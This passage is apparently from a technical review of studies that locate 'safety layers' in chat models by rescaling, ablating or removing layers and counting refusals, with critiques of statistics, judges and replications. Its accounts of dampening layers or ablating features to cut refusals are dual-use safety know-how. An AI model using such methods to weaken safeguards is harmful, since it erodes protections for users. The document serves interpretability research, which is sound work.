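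Filtering also changes which answers are in the sample. With 4 of Qwen's 28 layers removed, the judge found harmful help in 26 of 260 answers, or 10%. Only 37 answers passed the filter, and 10 of those contained harmful help, so the rate rose to 27%. Azizi and colleagues warn against reading much into that figure. Next to each result, they report the share of answers that passed the filter so that readers can spot such cases.

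An alternative is to keep broken answers in the sample and give them their own label. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) does this for a method that pushes a model towards refusing. Of the model's answers to harmful prompts, 91.2% were explicit refusals, 4.6% changed the subject, 2.8% were incoherent or cut off, and 1.4% complied harmlessly. If the method had merely damaged the model, far more answers should have been incoherent or cut off. This seems a better way to present the results, because the percentages are taken over the same number of answers at every strength of intervention.

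Answer length is another source of error, since a longer answer has more chances to include a refusal phrase or something useful. For each prompt, Azizi and colleagues cut all the answers to the length of the shortest one produced at any depth. Some models used their whole token budget on reasoning before answering. For those, the researchers capped the reasoning, forced the model to answer and scored only the answer.

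Another measure requires no generated text. It checks which is more probable, a fixed sentence that begins to comply or a fixed refusal. It therefore needs no judge, which could be misled, and no control for answer length. But it fails on the 7-layer Qwen model as well. The complying sentence was more probable on 85% of harmful prompts, up from 2.5% in the intact model, yet by another method the same broken model refused 95% of harmful prompts.

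Neither figure is much evidence about refusal. The log probability of the complying sentence fell from −2.8 to −13.2, so the comparison was between two sentences that the model was very unlikely to write. Subtracting the change on harmless prompts doesn't solve this. The margin in favour of complying grew by 2.82 on harmful prompts and by 1.94 on harmless ones, a difference of 0.88 (95% interval 0.59 to 1.17). Someone who saw only this result would conclude that removing layers had specifically weakened the refusal of harmful requests. Researchers need to report the probabilities of the two sentences as well as the difference between them.

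### Refusals that turn into deflections

A model can also stay fluent and keep withholding information in replies that no longer look like refusals. Khindkar and Povarova found this with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that splits the residual stream into many features, few of which are active at once. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, they switched off 250 features linked to questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt. They then tested the model on 20 such questions.

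Their phrase-based classifier counted 20 refusals before the ablation and 7 after it. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the same answers into formal refusals, deflections (which change the subject or reframe the request without openly declining) and neither. It found 13 formal refusals and 7 deflections before the ablation, and 8 formal refusals, 10 deflections and 2 answers that were neither after it. So although the phrase count fell by about two thirds, the model still refused or deflected 18 of the 20 questions by the judge's labels. The model's compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose by only 0.20 (95% interval −0.15 to 0.55).

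When harm-related features at the same layer were switched off, the count of refusal phrases on harmful prompts fell less, from 20 to 11, but compliance rose more, by 0.85 (interval 0.30 to 1.50). Ranking the two ablations by lost refusal phrases would therefore put first the one that changed compliance less. The samples are small, and Khindkar and Povarova ablated features within a layer rather than whole layers, so their result shows that this error can happen, but not how common it is in layer studies.

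The error seems especially likely in late layers, which may affect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. When Khindkar and Povarova switched off harm-related features at layer 31 of 42, the model often replaced first-person refusals with impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous.

A judge model can label the kind of refusal as well as its presence. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), the judge matched human labels of how the tested model responded on 95 of 100 answers (kappa 0.857). It also correctly identified the stated rationale in 72 of the 77 answers that did not comply. Those answers came from intact models, so a layer study would still need to check the judge on answers from its modified models.

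### The minimum set of controls

Any sufficiently large disturbance may change the refusal count, so a study should make an equal-sized change to other layers as a control. Using the same α on the same number of layers doesn't guarantee this, because some layers write much longer vectors than others. The study should instead measure how far each intervention moves the residual stream and adjust α until the distances match. Azizi and colleagues used a similar control when they added a refusal direction to a looped model's state. This raised the refusal gap from −0.170 to +0.220, while adding a random vector of the same length raised it to −0.050.

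The modified model also needs a capability test, under the same decoding settings as the refusal test. Maths accuracy may reveal damage before the text looks broken. With one layer removed from Qwen3-1.7B, 98% of answers to harmful prompts still passed the filter, but the model solved 76 of 120 maths problems, down from 88.

Harmless prompts should include ordinary requests as well as borderline ones. If the model starts to refuse only the borderline prompts, its threshold for refusal may have moved, but if it also refuses to explain how to learn Spanish, the intervention has caused some other problem.

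Finally, every difference needs an uncertainty interval. A common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, recalculates the result for each draw and reports the range containing the middle 95% of results. Each draw should keep the intact and modified models' answers to the same prompt together. Even the fall from 88 to 76 maths problems is uncertain. If we treat the two runs as independent, its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 22 percentage points. These intervals don't account for randomness in how a model generates its answers. When Azizi and colleagues sampled answers with three random seeds, the refusal gap varied with a standard deviation of up to 0.061. The intervals also don't account for the search over layers. If a researcher tries thirty blocks and picks the one with the largest effect, some of that effect is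 probably luck, so the researcher should measure it again on new prompts.

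## Rescaling a block of layers to find the safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models*, set the pattern for rescaling studies of refusal. Li and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025 under a slightly different title. They began with a rough guess about which layers matter, multiplied the weights of those layers by a factor α, and moved the edges of the block until the change in refusals was as large as they could make it. In each of four small chat models, they ended with a block of five to nine neighbouring layers:

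| Model | Layers in the model | α | Safety layers | Borderline prompts refused, out of 721 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 1.2 | 6–12 | 371 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 32 | 1.15 | 6–14 | 297 |
| gemma-2b-it | 18 | 1.1 | 6–11 | 407 |
| Phi-3-mini | 32 | 0.8 | 11–15 | 149 |

Before rescaling, Llama-3 refused 139 of these prompts, Llama-2 refused 169 and Phi-3 refused 270. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 6 is the seventh. Li and colleagues place the blocks in the middle of the model, but in the three 32-layer models each block is entirely in the first half.

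These counts are good evidence that rescaling layers in these regions strongly affects refusals, but much weaker evidence for the regions' exact boundaries. Amplification also seems to have made Llama-3 refuse more harmful and harmless prompts alike, without making it better at telling them apart.

### Where harmful and harmless requests separate

To get their rough guess, Li and colleagues put 100 normal and 100 malicious questions into the same template. They recorded the vector at the last position after every layer, just before the model produced its first token. They then drew a random pair of questions 500 times and computed the cosine similarity of the two vectors at each layer. They did this for two normal questions, two malicious questions, and one of each.

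Cosine similarity is hard to compare across layers because equal changes in it can correspond to very different changes in angle. A fall from 1.00 to 0.95 means the angle grows by 18 degrees, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.50 means it grows by 3 degrees. Li and colleagues therefore converted the similarities to angles and, at each layer, compared the average angle of the mixed pairs with that of the normal pairs.

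The two averages were almost the same in the first few layers. A gap opened somewhere in the middle layers, widened quickly and then levelled off. The starting guess for the safety layers runs from the layer where the gap appears to the layer where it first levels off. Li and colleagues accept that this range is imprecise, because the method reduces vectors of thousands of numbers to one angle and averages over many different questions.

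It is also unclear what the gap measures. Pairs of malicious questions stayed similar to each other throughout the model, which Li and colleagues link to the fixed phrases that open most refusals. If malicious questions all lead to the same few opening words and normal questions lead to many different ones, the gap could appear because the last position has begun to encode a refusal. This would also explain why the three base models showed no gap, if they were not about to refuse, whether or not they detected harm. The models that did show a gap might have detected the harm several layers earlier, at the positions of the question.

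Li and colleagues consider a different objection, that the gap appears only because the two sets of questions differ as text. They reply that such a difference would show up from the earliest layers. This reply is weak because the last position starts with the same vector for every question, and any difference needs some layers to build up. Their better reply is that the base models produced no gap on the same questions, so a difference in subject matter is not enough to produce one in every model. But the training that turns a base model into an assistant changes much more than its safety, and could also change how the model groups ordinary subjects. Matched pairs like those in XSTest would test the objection more directly.

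The search might also have found somewhat different layers if it had used each model's own template. Li and colleagues used one general-purpose template for all four models, with a line of instructions, a heading for the question and a heading for the response. This makes comparison with the base models easier, but it isn't the format in which the developers trained these models to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that deleting the closing tokens of a model's own template lowers its refusal rate.

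### Moving the edges of the block

The main search uses refusals of borderline prompts, which Li and colleagues collected by looking for harmless questions that contain a dangerous-sounding verb. It works as follows:

1. Count how many of the 721 prompts the unmodified model refuses.
2. Multiply the weights of the layers in the starting block by α and count again.
3. Keep the first layer of the block where it is, move the last layer up or down one layer at a time, and keep the position that gives the most refusals.
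4. Keep that last layer where it is and move the first layer in the same way.

If the unmodified model already refuses many of the prompts, the researcher can choose an α below 1 and look for the fewest refusals. Each test is cheap, because the models usually reveal in the first 4 to 8 tokens whether they will refuse. These are the counts, with the chosen block in bold:

| Model and α | Moving the last layer | Moving the first layer |
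|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1.2 | 7–10: 272; 7–11: 241; **7–12: 283**; 7–13: 266; 7–14: 256 | 8–12: 334; 7–12: 283; **6–12: 371**; 5–12: 358; 4–12: 223 |
| Llama-2, 1.15 | 9–12: 187; 9–13: 227; **9–14: 237**; 9–15: 218; 9–16: 219 | 8–14: 263; 7–14: 268; **6–14: 297**; 5–14: 189; 4–14: 202 |
| gemma, 1.1 | 8–9: 310; 8–10: 335; **8–11: 368**; 8–12: 343; 8–13: 326 | 8–11: 368; 7–11: 371; **6–11: 407**; 5–11: 404; 4–11: 323 |
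| Phi-3, 0.8 | 11–13: 209; 11–14: 190; **11–15: 149**; 11–16: 181; 11–17: 189 | 13–15: 237; 12–15: 182; **11–15: 149**; 10–15: 177; 9–15: 163 |
| Phi-3, 1.2 | 11–13: 292; 11–14: 329; **11–15: 368**; 11–16: 311; 11–17: 299 | 13–15: 279; 12–15: 293; **11–15: 368**; 10–15: 350; 9–15: 330 |

The method works roughly as intended on Llama-2. Amplifying layers 9 to 12 raises the count from 169 to 187. Adding layers 13 and 14 raises it to 237, and adding layer 15 lowers it to 218, so the block ends at layer 14. Li and colleagues then extend the block toward the earlier layers. Adding layers 8, 7 and 6 raises the count to 297, and adding layer 5 lowers it to 189, so the block starts at layer 6.

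Phi-3 provides the best evidence in the study, because Li and colleagues tested both dampening and amplifying its layers. Dampening layers 11 to 15 lowered the number of refusals from 270 to 149, and amplifying the same layers raised it to 368. Damage to the model might explain the fall, since a search for refusal phrases counts garbled text as an answer. But damage is a poor explanation for the rise, because garbled text rarely contains those phrases.

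The two Phi-3 searches also give consistent results for most individual layers. Both include the same eight steps that add a single layer to the block, and in seven of these the count moves in opposite directions when the layer is dampened and when it is amplified. For example, adding layer 15 lowers the count by 41 at α = 0.8 and raises it by 39 at α = 1.2. The exception is layer 9, which lowers the count in both cases, by 14 and 20. If these changes were only noise, we would expect about four of the eight to reverse, so the counts probably reflect real properties of the layers.

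### The choice of α

To choose α, Li and colleagues started at 1 and moved away in steps of 0.05, trying several blocks at each step, until the standard deviation of the counts across those blocks reached a threshold. They suggest a threshold of about 15 to 20 prompts out of 721. At α = 1.05, the standard deviation averaged only 2.4 across Llama-3 and Llama-2, too low to show whether an added layer belonged to the block.

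They explain that a factor so close to 1 changes the number of refusals only slightly. This is true of Llama-2, which went from 169 refusals to between 183 and 187. But amplifying layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3 by 1.05 raised its count from 139 to 199, which is over 40% of the rise at α = 1.2 for a quarter of the change in α. Llama-3's refusals are therefore quite sensitive to a small increase in α. The small differences were between the counts for neighbouring blocks.

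Rescaling the layers only slightly keeps the model close to its normal state, so it is unlikely to malfunction. But 721 yes-or-no answers can't resolve the small differences this produces. A continuous score, such as the probability that the model opens with a refusal word, might resolve them. These scores are unreliable in a badly damaged model, but a factor of 1.05 should do little damage.

At the other end of the range, amplifying the same six layers by 1.5 produced the looping answer about smiles. Li and colleagues expect the model to stay coherent if they stop at the first α with enough variation. But their rule doesn't test for coherence, and a malfunction that affects some blocks more than others would itself increase the variation and help α pass the threshold. A maths test or a sample of ordinary questions at the chosen α would have helped rule this out.

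The rule also guarantees that the search will find a peak, because it strengthens the rescaling until the counts differ, and any set of differing counts has a maximum. A peak alone is therefore not evidence that a model has safety layers. Better evidence is the size of the change, the agreement between two values of α in Phi-3, and the roughly similar position of the blocks in different models.

### How firm the boundaries are

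Some of the boundaries rest on very few prompts. In gemma, the block starting at layer 6 led to 407 refusals and the block starting at layer 5 led to 404. In the most favourable case, where adding layer 5 changed the answer to exactly three prompts, all in the same direction, a two-sided sign test would still give a p-value of 0.25, so three prompts are not enough to decide that layer 5 is outside the block. Li and colleagues also considered differences of 2 to 5 prompts too small to interpret at α = 1.05.

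The search tests only a small share of the possible blocks. A model with 32 layers has 528 contiguous blocks, and the table has ten for Llama-2. Li and colleagues chose layer 14 as the end of the Llama-2 block when the block started at layer 9. They then moved the start to layer 6 but didn't retest the end, so the table has no count for layers 6 to 13 or 6 to 15. Because the layers interact, the best end may change when the start does.

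The table also stops two layers beyond each chosen edge, and the counts don't always keep moving away from the value at that edge. In Phi-3 at α = 0.8, adding layer 10 raised the count from 149 to 177, but then adding layer 9 lowered it to 163. Adding one or two more layers might have brought it below 149.

A drop in the count is an unreliable signal to stop the search. In Llama-3, adding layer 11 to layers 7–10 lowered the count by 31, but then adding layer 12 raised it by 42. At the other edge, adding layer 7 to layers 8–12 lowered the count by 51, but then adding layer 6 raised it by 88. Stopping at the first drop would have given different edges.

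These drops also make the block harder to interpret. According to Li and colleagues, a layer belongs to the safety layers if adding it raises the count at α above 1, and has little or nothing to do with safety if adding it lowers the count. By that rule, layers 7 and 11 don't belong. They are in Llama-3's final block because the block has to be contiguous and their neighbours raised the count by more than layers 7 and 11 lowered it. The search therefore finds a good contiguous block, but it doesn't show that every layer in the block contributes to refusal.

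### Testing the dilution explanation

Li and colleagues explain that amplifying an irrelevant layer lowers the number of refusals because it "dilutes the proportion of security parameters" in the model. Normalization is a plausible mechanism, since amplifying the layer lengthens the residual stream vector, and normalizing that vector then gives everything else in it less weight.

The paper gives no formula, but its counts can be compared with predictions from a simple version of the idea. In this version, every layer in the best block found so far contributes to safety, any layer added to it is irrelevant, and the effect on refusals is proportional to the share of safety layers among the rescaled ones. Amplifying layers 6 to 14 of Llama-2 added 128 refusals. If layer 5 is irrelevant, nine of the ten layers from 5 to 14 are safety layers, so the rise should shrink to nine tenths of 128, or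 115. The model should then refuse 169 + 115 = 284 prompts, but it refused only 189.

The next table makes the same comparison for each model with a known starting count. Each cell lists the predicted count, then the observed one.

| Model and α | One layer added at the end | Two added at the end | One added at the start | Two added at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1.2 | 262, 266 | 247, 256 | 342, 358 | 319, 223 |
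| Llama-2, 1.15 | 227, 218 | 220, 219 | 284, 189 | 274, 202 |
| Phi-3, 0.8 | 169, 181 | 184, 189 | 169, 177 | 184, 163 |
| Phi-3, 1.2 | 352, 311 | 340, 299 | 352, 350 | 340, 330 |

The dilution prediction is within 21 prompts of the observed count in 11 of the 16 cases. This is only a modest success, since many of the predicted drops are about that small, but dilution could well explain the effect of adding layers 13 and 14 to the block in Llama-3.

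In the other five cases, refusals fell by 41 to 96 more prompts than dilution predicts. The largest errors come from layer 5 in Llama-2 and layer 4 in Llama-3, which are just before the block. Adding layer 4 to the block cut refusals from 358 to 223 in Llama-3 and from 404 to 323 in gemma. In these three models, the largest one-step change in refusals during the search came from a layer that the method classifies as unimportant.

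Dilution is also an unlikely explanation for layer 5 in Llama-2. At α = 1.15, the attention writes of layers 6 to 14 are about 1.32 times their normal size and the MLP writes about 1.52 times. To cancel even the smaller increase, the residual stream would have to become 32% longer, but layer 5's own write grows by at most about 52%. Even if that write pointed exactly along the stream, at its normal size it would have to make up about 60% of the stream's length, which is a lot for one layer when the stream also holds the embedding and the writes of five earlier layers.

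Layer 5 may instead push against refusal, so that amplifying it cancels much of what the later layers do. This is the most natural reading of the drop from 297 to 189, but the counts also fit at least two others. Amplifying layer 5 may give layers 6 to 14 an input they can't process properly. Or amplifying ten layers may be enough to break the model's output, in which case the phrase search would count some garbled answers as compliance.

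Amplifying layer 5 alone would help separate these explanations. If the count fell well below 169 while the model stayed fluent, layer 5 would be reducing refusal on its own. If the count barely changed, the drop would have to come from layer 5's interaction with the amplified block. Reading a sample of the answers for layers 5 to 14 would show whether the text had become incoherent.

On any of these explanations, layer 5 is relevant to the result. The method has no category for a layer that lowers refusals, because it treats every drop in refusals at α above 1 as dilution. Its output is therefore best described as the block that, of those tested, raises refusals most when amplified. Layers that lower refusals could lie just outside that block.

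### More refusals without better discrimination

Li and colleagues describe the safety layers as crucial for distinguishing malicious queries from normal ones. Their results on malicious prompts provide a rough test of this for Llama-3. Amplifying layers 7 to 12 reduced the number of questions the model answered from 29 to 9, out of a public set of 520. Amplifying layers 6 to 12 also left 9.

If we count as a refusal every malicious question that the model didn't tend to answer, we can put these results next to the borderline counts. The last two columns give the signal detection measures d′ (discrimination) and c (negative when the model is inclined to refuse).

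| Layers amplified | Malicious refused | Borderline refused | Refusal gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 19.3% | 75.1 points | 2.46 | −0.36 |
| 7–12 | 98.3% | 39.3% | 59.0 points | 2.39 | −0.92 |
| 6–12 | 98.3% | 51.5% | 46.8 points | 2.08 | −1.07 |

Amplifying layers 7 to 12 mostly made Llama-3 more likely to refuse questions in general. It refused 20 more malicious questions and 144 more harmless ones. The gap between the two refusal rates narrowed by 16 points, but d′, which measures how well refusals separate malicious from harmless questions, hardly changed. When layer 6 was amplified too, d′ fell.

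The d′ values are uncertain because they depend heavily on the 9 malicious questions that the model still tended to answer. The two sets of prompts also aren't matched by subject, and borderline prompts are harder to classify than ordinary harmless ones. Still, these figures give no evidence that the amplified model was better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests.

The block may still play a part in recognizing harm. Amplifying a layer that detects dangerous words could produce the same counts as amplifying one that only helps turn that detection into a refusal. Asking the amplified model whether each question is harmful would help distinguish these cases.

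The counts also can't show whether the amplified model had started to refuse ordinary requests, because all 721 prompts in the search contain a dangerous-sounding verb.

### The three-stage account

Li and colleagues also propose that the layers of a safety-trained model form three stages. The layers before the safety layers do preliminary processing of the sentence, the safety layers detect malicious intent, and the layers after them interpret the sentence.

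Part of their evidence comes from attention maps for Llama-2-7b-chat and Phi-3-mini, made with a few short malicious and harmless questions. Before the safety layers, the models mostly attended to grammatical words such as "how" and "the". Within the safety layers, attention shifted towards words that carry meaning, and after them it concentrated on key phrases. This fits the similarity measurements, in which pairs of normal questions began to vary noticeably in how similar their vectors were only after the safety layers. Li and colleagues also draw on an experiment in which they copied later layers into a base model.

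These observations fit the three stages but are only a weak test of them. The researchers marked the safety layers on the attention maps after finding them by rescaling, and a gradual shift in attention would look like three stages wherever the boundaries were drawn. Attention scores show which positions a layer takes information from, but not what its MLP does with that information. The late divergence between normal questions may also have a simpler cause, since the last position has to select the first word of the answer near the end of the model, and different questions need different first words.

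The order of the stages is also hard to accept as stated. Whether "kill" is dangerous depends on whether the question is about a person or a Python process, so a model can't reliably detect malicious intent before it has determined what the sentence means. Detection might use a cruder reading of the words, which would explain why these models refuse harmless questions with violent verbs, but this fits poorly with evidence from Zhao and colleagues that over-refusal often arises after the model has correctly recognized a request as harmless.

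## Repeating the search with other prompts, other judges and single layers

If layers 6 to 12 of Llama-3 matter most for refusal, researchers who use other prompts or count refusals differently should find roughly the same layers. Two groups have repeated parts of the search. Li, Su and colleagues got much the same similarity measurements with new harmful questions, but could not reproduce the refusal counts. Li, Li and colleagues, who developed LARF, rescaled single layers instead of blocks, and the layer they picked in Llama-3 lies just outside the original block. The evidence that these models have a sensitive region somewhere has held up reasonably well, unlike the evidence for where it starts and ends.

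### Three criteria for a safety region

Li, Su and colleagues use "safety region" for any part of a model's weights, from single weights to whole layers, that is supposed to govern how safely the model answers. They argue that a useful region should meet three criteria. Changing the region should change the model's answers to safety-related questions (reliability) and leave its other abilities alone (locality). Different sets of safety prompts should also lead to the same region (convergent identifiability). They found that earlier work had mostly checked reliability and locality to some extent, but not convergent identifiability.

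To measure convergence, they divide the number of components that all the regions share by the number that appear in at least one of them. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = |R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ| / |R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ|

Identical regions have an IoU of 1. Layers 9–14 and 9–16 have six layers in common out of the eight they cover together, so their IoU is 0.75. Layers 9–14 and 9–29 have six in common out of 21, so their IoU is 0.29.

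They ran three methods that select something smaller than a layer (single weights, neurons, or parts of add-on matrices used in fine-tuning) on ten prompt sets each. The IoU was between 0.28 and 0.72 in nearly every case, and 0.01 in one. They call this low to moderate overlap. The values are below the ideal of 1, but two random selections of 1% of the weights would have an IoU of only about 0.005. Using ten sets also pushes the IoU down, because each added set can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union.

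Removing every component that the same method also selected for ordinary requests gave a more worrying result. For the neuron method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the IoU fell from 0.62 to 0.16. Much of the overlap between the ten prompt sets therefore seems to come from components that the model also uses for harmless questions.

Prompts sampled from one collection can make a region look more stable than it is. Nine of the ten sets were samples from one public collection, and the tenth was the set from the original study of the method. For the neuron method on Llama-3, adding the last of the nine samples lowered the IoU by only 3.3%, which looks like convergence. Adding the original set last instead lowered it by 23.7%.

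### The similarity measurements repeat

The search for safety layers begins by comparing the last-position vectors of normal and malicious questions. Li, Su and colleagues first repeated this comparison with the original 100 questions of each kind, then replaced the malicious questions with nine new sets. In all four models, the angle gap between the mixed pairs and the normal pairs followed the same course as before, at nearly the same positions.

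Li and colleagues had already repeated the measurement with each model's own chat template in place of their general-purpose one, and the layers where the gap appeared and levelled off stayed largely the same. This is some evidence that the general-purpose template didn't lead them to the wrong layers, but they ran this check only on the similarity stage. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) also reports a gap that starts in the middle layers, widens steeply and then levels off.

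So the gap is robust, but the ten prompt sets are less varied than their number suggests. The nine new sets all came from the same collection, and Li, Su and colleagues compared every set with the same 100 normal questions. Any peculiarity in those questions would have affected all ten measurements.

The repetitions also leave the meaning of the gap unsettled, because they test only whether it is stable. The 2025 study presents the gap as direct validation that safety layers exist. But if the gap opens because the last position has begun to encode a refusal, a new set of malicious questions that the model refuses will produce it again.

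### The refusal counts do not repeat

For the rescaling stage, Li, Su and colleagues kept the original values of α and searched for the last layer of the block. They scored the answers with phrase lists and with GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. They used the original borderline prompts and two new sets of the same size, drawn equally from OR-Bench's ten categories.

| Model and α | Last layer in the original search | Result of the repetition |
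|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 1.15 | 14 | Could not match the refusal count of the unmodified model; several peaks on the OR-Bench sets; peaks listed at 16, 20, 24 and 29 |
| Llama-3, 1.2 | 12 | Counts of a different size on the original prompts; peaks listed at 13, 16 and 28 |
| gemma, 1.1 | 11 | Smooth curve on the original prompts, with no precise peak |
| Phi-3, 0.8 | 15 | Lowest count at the last layer of the model on the original prompts; no minimum found on the OR-Bench sets |

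They conclude that the effect of rescaling on over-refusal depends on the data. They claim several peaks on one curve only for Llama-2. For Llama-3, they say the peaks don't coincide, so the three numbers could each be the peak for a different prompt set.

The mismatch in Llama-2's starting count is the most awkward result for the original study because it involves no rescaling. Li and colleagues reported 169 refusals from the unmodified model, and neither of the new scoring methods reproduced this. The two groups report different prompt set sizes (721 and 731), but ten extra prompts can change the count by at most ten. The new scoring is not an obvious cause either, since both methods agreed closely with a human reader on this model's answers. The remaining possibilities are that the original scorer counted answers differently from a human reader, or that the model answered differently because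 of some detail of the set-up, such as the decoding settings. The missing scoring code would help decide between these.

The peaks at layers 20, 24 and 29 are harder to interpret. They don't contradict any count that Li and colleagues printed, because their table for Llama-2 stops at layer 16. Its last two counts, 218 at layer 15 and 219 at layer 16, may even be the start of a second rise. But their algorithm is meant to find the end layer with the most refusals, so a higher peak at a later layer would mean that the search had stopped too soon.

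Noise would also produce several peaks. Suppose that beyond some layer the count only drifts, and is as likely to go up as down with each layer added. A peak, meaning a step up followed by a step down, would then occur at about a quarter of the layers, or about five times in twenty possible end layers. In that case the peaks at 20, 24 and 29 would not be evidence that refusal is spread over separate groups of layers. Beyond that layer, the count would carry no information about where the block should end, so taking its maximum would still be an unreliable way to locate the edge.

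Longer blocks also disturb the model more. A block from layer 9 to layer 29 covers 21 of Llama-2's 32 layers, and the changes compound from one layer to the next. This could explain the result for Phi-3. If Phi-3 becomes less coherent with every dampened layer, its refusals should keep falling until the block reaches the end of the model, whichever layers compute refusal. A maths test at each block length would show whether Phi-3 lost coherence in this way. A rise in the judge's "not sure" labels as the block grew might also show it.

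The repetition is also limited because Li, Su and colleagues fixed the first layer of the block at the position from the similarity stage and moved only the last one. In the original search, the sharpest changes came at the start of the block, such as the drop when layer 5 joined Llama-2's block. The repetition therefore covered the end where the original evidence was weaker and left the sharp drops just before the block untested. Fixing the start also meant that any two blocks the search could return had to overlap, so agreement between them would have been weaker evidence than it looked.

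Li and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. So far, the exact upper edges of the safety layers have no independent support. Failing to reproduce those edges is weaker evidence against the broader claim that refusals are unusually sensitive to layers in this part of the network, because Li, Su and colleagues did not compare these blocks with equally long blocks elsewhere. One possibility they list is that a safety region is a rough area without a precise boundary.

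### Rescaling one layer at a time

Li, Li and colleagues needed a single layer whose vectors they could use to filter fine-tuning data, so they had no edges to find. If c⁺ and c⁻ are the refusal counts with layer l scaled by 1 + α and by 1 − α, its sensitivity score is

k(l) = max over α of [c⁺(l, α) − c⁻(l, α)] / α, with α = 0.1 or 0.2

The search picks the layer with the highest score. Here are invented counts for four layers of a model that normally refuses 50 of 110 prompts:

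| Layer | × 0.8 | × 0.9 | × 1.1 | × 1.2 | Result at α = 0.1 | Result at α = 0.2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 42 | 60 | 74 | 180 | 220 | 220 |
| Q | 38 | 40 | 64 | 60 | 240 | 110 | 240 |
| R | 31 | 44 | 43 | 30 | −10 | −5 | −5 |
| S | 72 | 62 | 39 | 29 | −230 | −215 | −215 |

Layer R shows an advantage of this score over a one-sided test. Amplifying R and dampening it both reduce refusals, as we would expect if any disturbance damages the model, so the two effects nearly cancel in the score. In a search that only dampened layers, R would have scored a loss of 19 refusals.

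Layer S affects refusals about as much as P and Q do, but in the opposite direction, so neither this method nor the original search can select a layer like it. In the printed algorithm, every score starts at 0 and can only rise, so R and S would get the same score.

Q beats P because of its refusal count at a factor of 1.1. With just three fewer refusals there, Q would score 210 and P would win. One prompt is worth 10 points at α = 0.1 but only 5 at α = 0.2, so taking the larger of the two results favours lucky counts at the smaller factor.

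The real search used 110 prompts, which an uncensored version of Llama-3.1-8B generated by pairing dangerous-sounding verbs with innocent purposes. It scored the first 32 tokens of each answer using a list of phrases. The last column below converts each score to a number of prompts, and the conversion depends on the α that produced the score.

| Model | Most sensitive layer | Score | Difference in refusals between amplifying and dampening (α = 0.1 or 0.2) |
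|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13 | 370 | 37 or 74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13 | 310 | 31 or 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18 | 280 | 28 or 56 |
| Qwen2 | 25 | 210 | 21 or 42 |
| Phi-3-mini | 21 | 150 | 15 or 30 |
| Mistral-v0.2 | 16 | 140 | 14 or 28 |

For Llama-3, a modest change to one layer changed the outcome for at least a third of the prompts. That effect is too large to be sampling noise, although layer 13's lead over its neighbours might be. The match between Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 is mildly reassuring, but the models are closely related and were tested on the same prompts. The two Qwen models are also from one family, but their most sensitive layers are seven apart.

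### The disagreement over Llama-3 and Phi-3

Layer 13 is the first layer after the original block, because both groups number their layers from 0. Li, Li and colleagues do so in their formulas, and they call the last of Llama-3's 32 layers the 31st. If they had started from 1, their 13th layer would be layer 12 in the original numbering, and the two searches would agree.

The single-layer search could hardly have confirmed the block anyway, because Li, Li and colleagues tested only layers from 11 onwards. Their stated reason is that earlier layers lack safety awareness, for which they cite Li and colleagues. The block does begin at layer 11 in Phi-3, but in Llama-3 it begins at layer 6. The search therefore left out five of the seven layers in Llama-3's block, and any of them might have scored higher than layer 13.

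Those untested layers may matter. In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), which copies weights from safety-trained models into their base models, layers 8–11 come first in all six searches.

Phi-3 allows a fairer comparison, because the single-layer search covered all of its original block, layers 11 to 15, and still selected layer 21. Li and colleagues never tested that layer, since their table ends at 17. If dampening layer 21 reduces refusals, that would also fit the repetition by Li, Su and colleagues, in which refusals were lowest only when the dampened block extended to the end of the model. Layer 21's score of 150 is one of the lowest in the table, so the case for that layer is not strong. Still, it is the best evidence so far that the original search missed an important layer by stopping early.

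In Llama-3, the two searches give layer 13 opposite effects. Amplified alone, it sharply increased refusals. Amplified together with layers 7–12, it lowered the count from 283 to 266. The original counts fill three cells of this table:

| Refusals out of 721, α = 1.2 | Layers 7–12 normal | Layers 7–12 amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 13 normal | 139 | 283 |
| Layer 13 amplified | not reported | 266 |

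If the layers acted independently, amplifying layer 13 alone would also lower the count by 17, to 122. The single-layer search suggests that the count would rise above 139. If so, the effect of layer 13 depends on what the layers before it are doing, and we can't say whether it is a safety layer without specifying the state of the rest of the model. However, the two groups used different prompts, which could partly explain the conflict. One more run on the original 721 prompts would fill the missing cell.

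There is also a little evidence for layers like S in the invented example. *BlockCert* (2025) describes an experiment that rescaled the write of one MLP, in block 15 of TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, a very small chat model. The unmodified model refused none of 12 harmful prompts. It refused 1 when the write was half its normal size, 3 at about a third, and 4 with the write removed completely, at which point its answers to harmless prompts began to get worse. Dampening this MLP therefore seemed to increase refusals, but with only 12 prompts, even the change from 0 to 4 could be chance (two-sided sign test, p = 0.125).

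### Why two careful searches can disagree

The refusal count can only change on prompts where the model is close to switching between answering and refusing, and each set contains different prompts of that kind. The original set and the LARF set both rely on dangerous-sounding verbs, while OR-Bench prompts are rewritten toxic requests. A layer that responds strongly to words like "kill" might have the largest effect on prompts with such verbs but much less effect on a harmless question about privacy.

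The layers selected also depend on which prompts are compared. In a representation analysis, *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) finds that harmful and over-refused prompts are distinguishable at certain intermediate layers, then increasingly overlap in later ones. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, a search for this separation selects a single layer, while comparing harmful with benign prompts selects a whole block of layers. Both selections can be correct because the two comparisons locate different distinctions.

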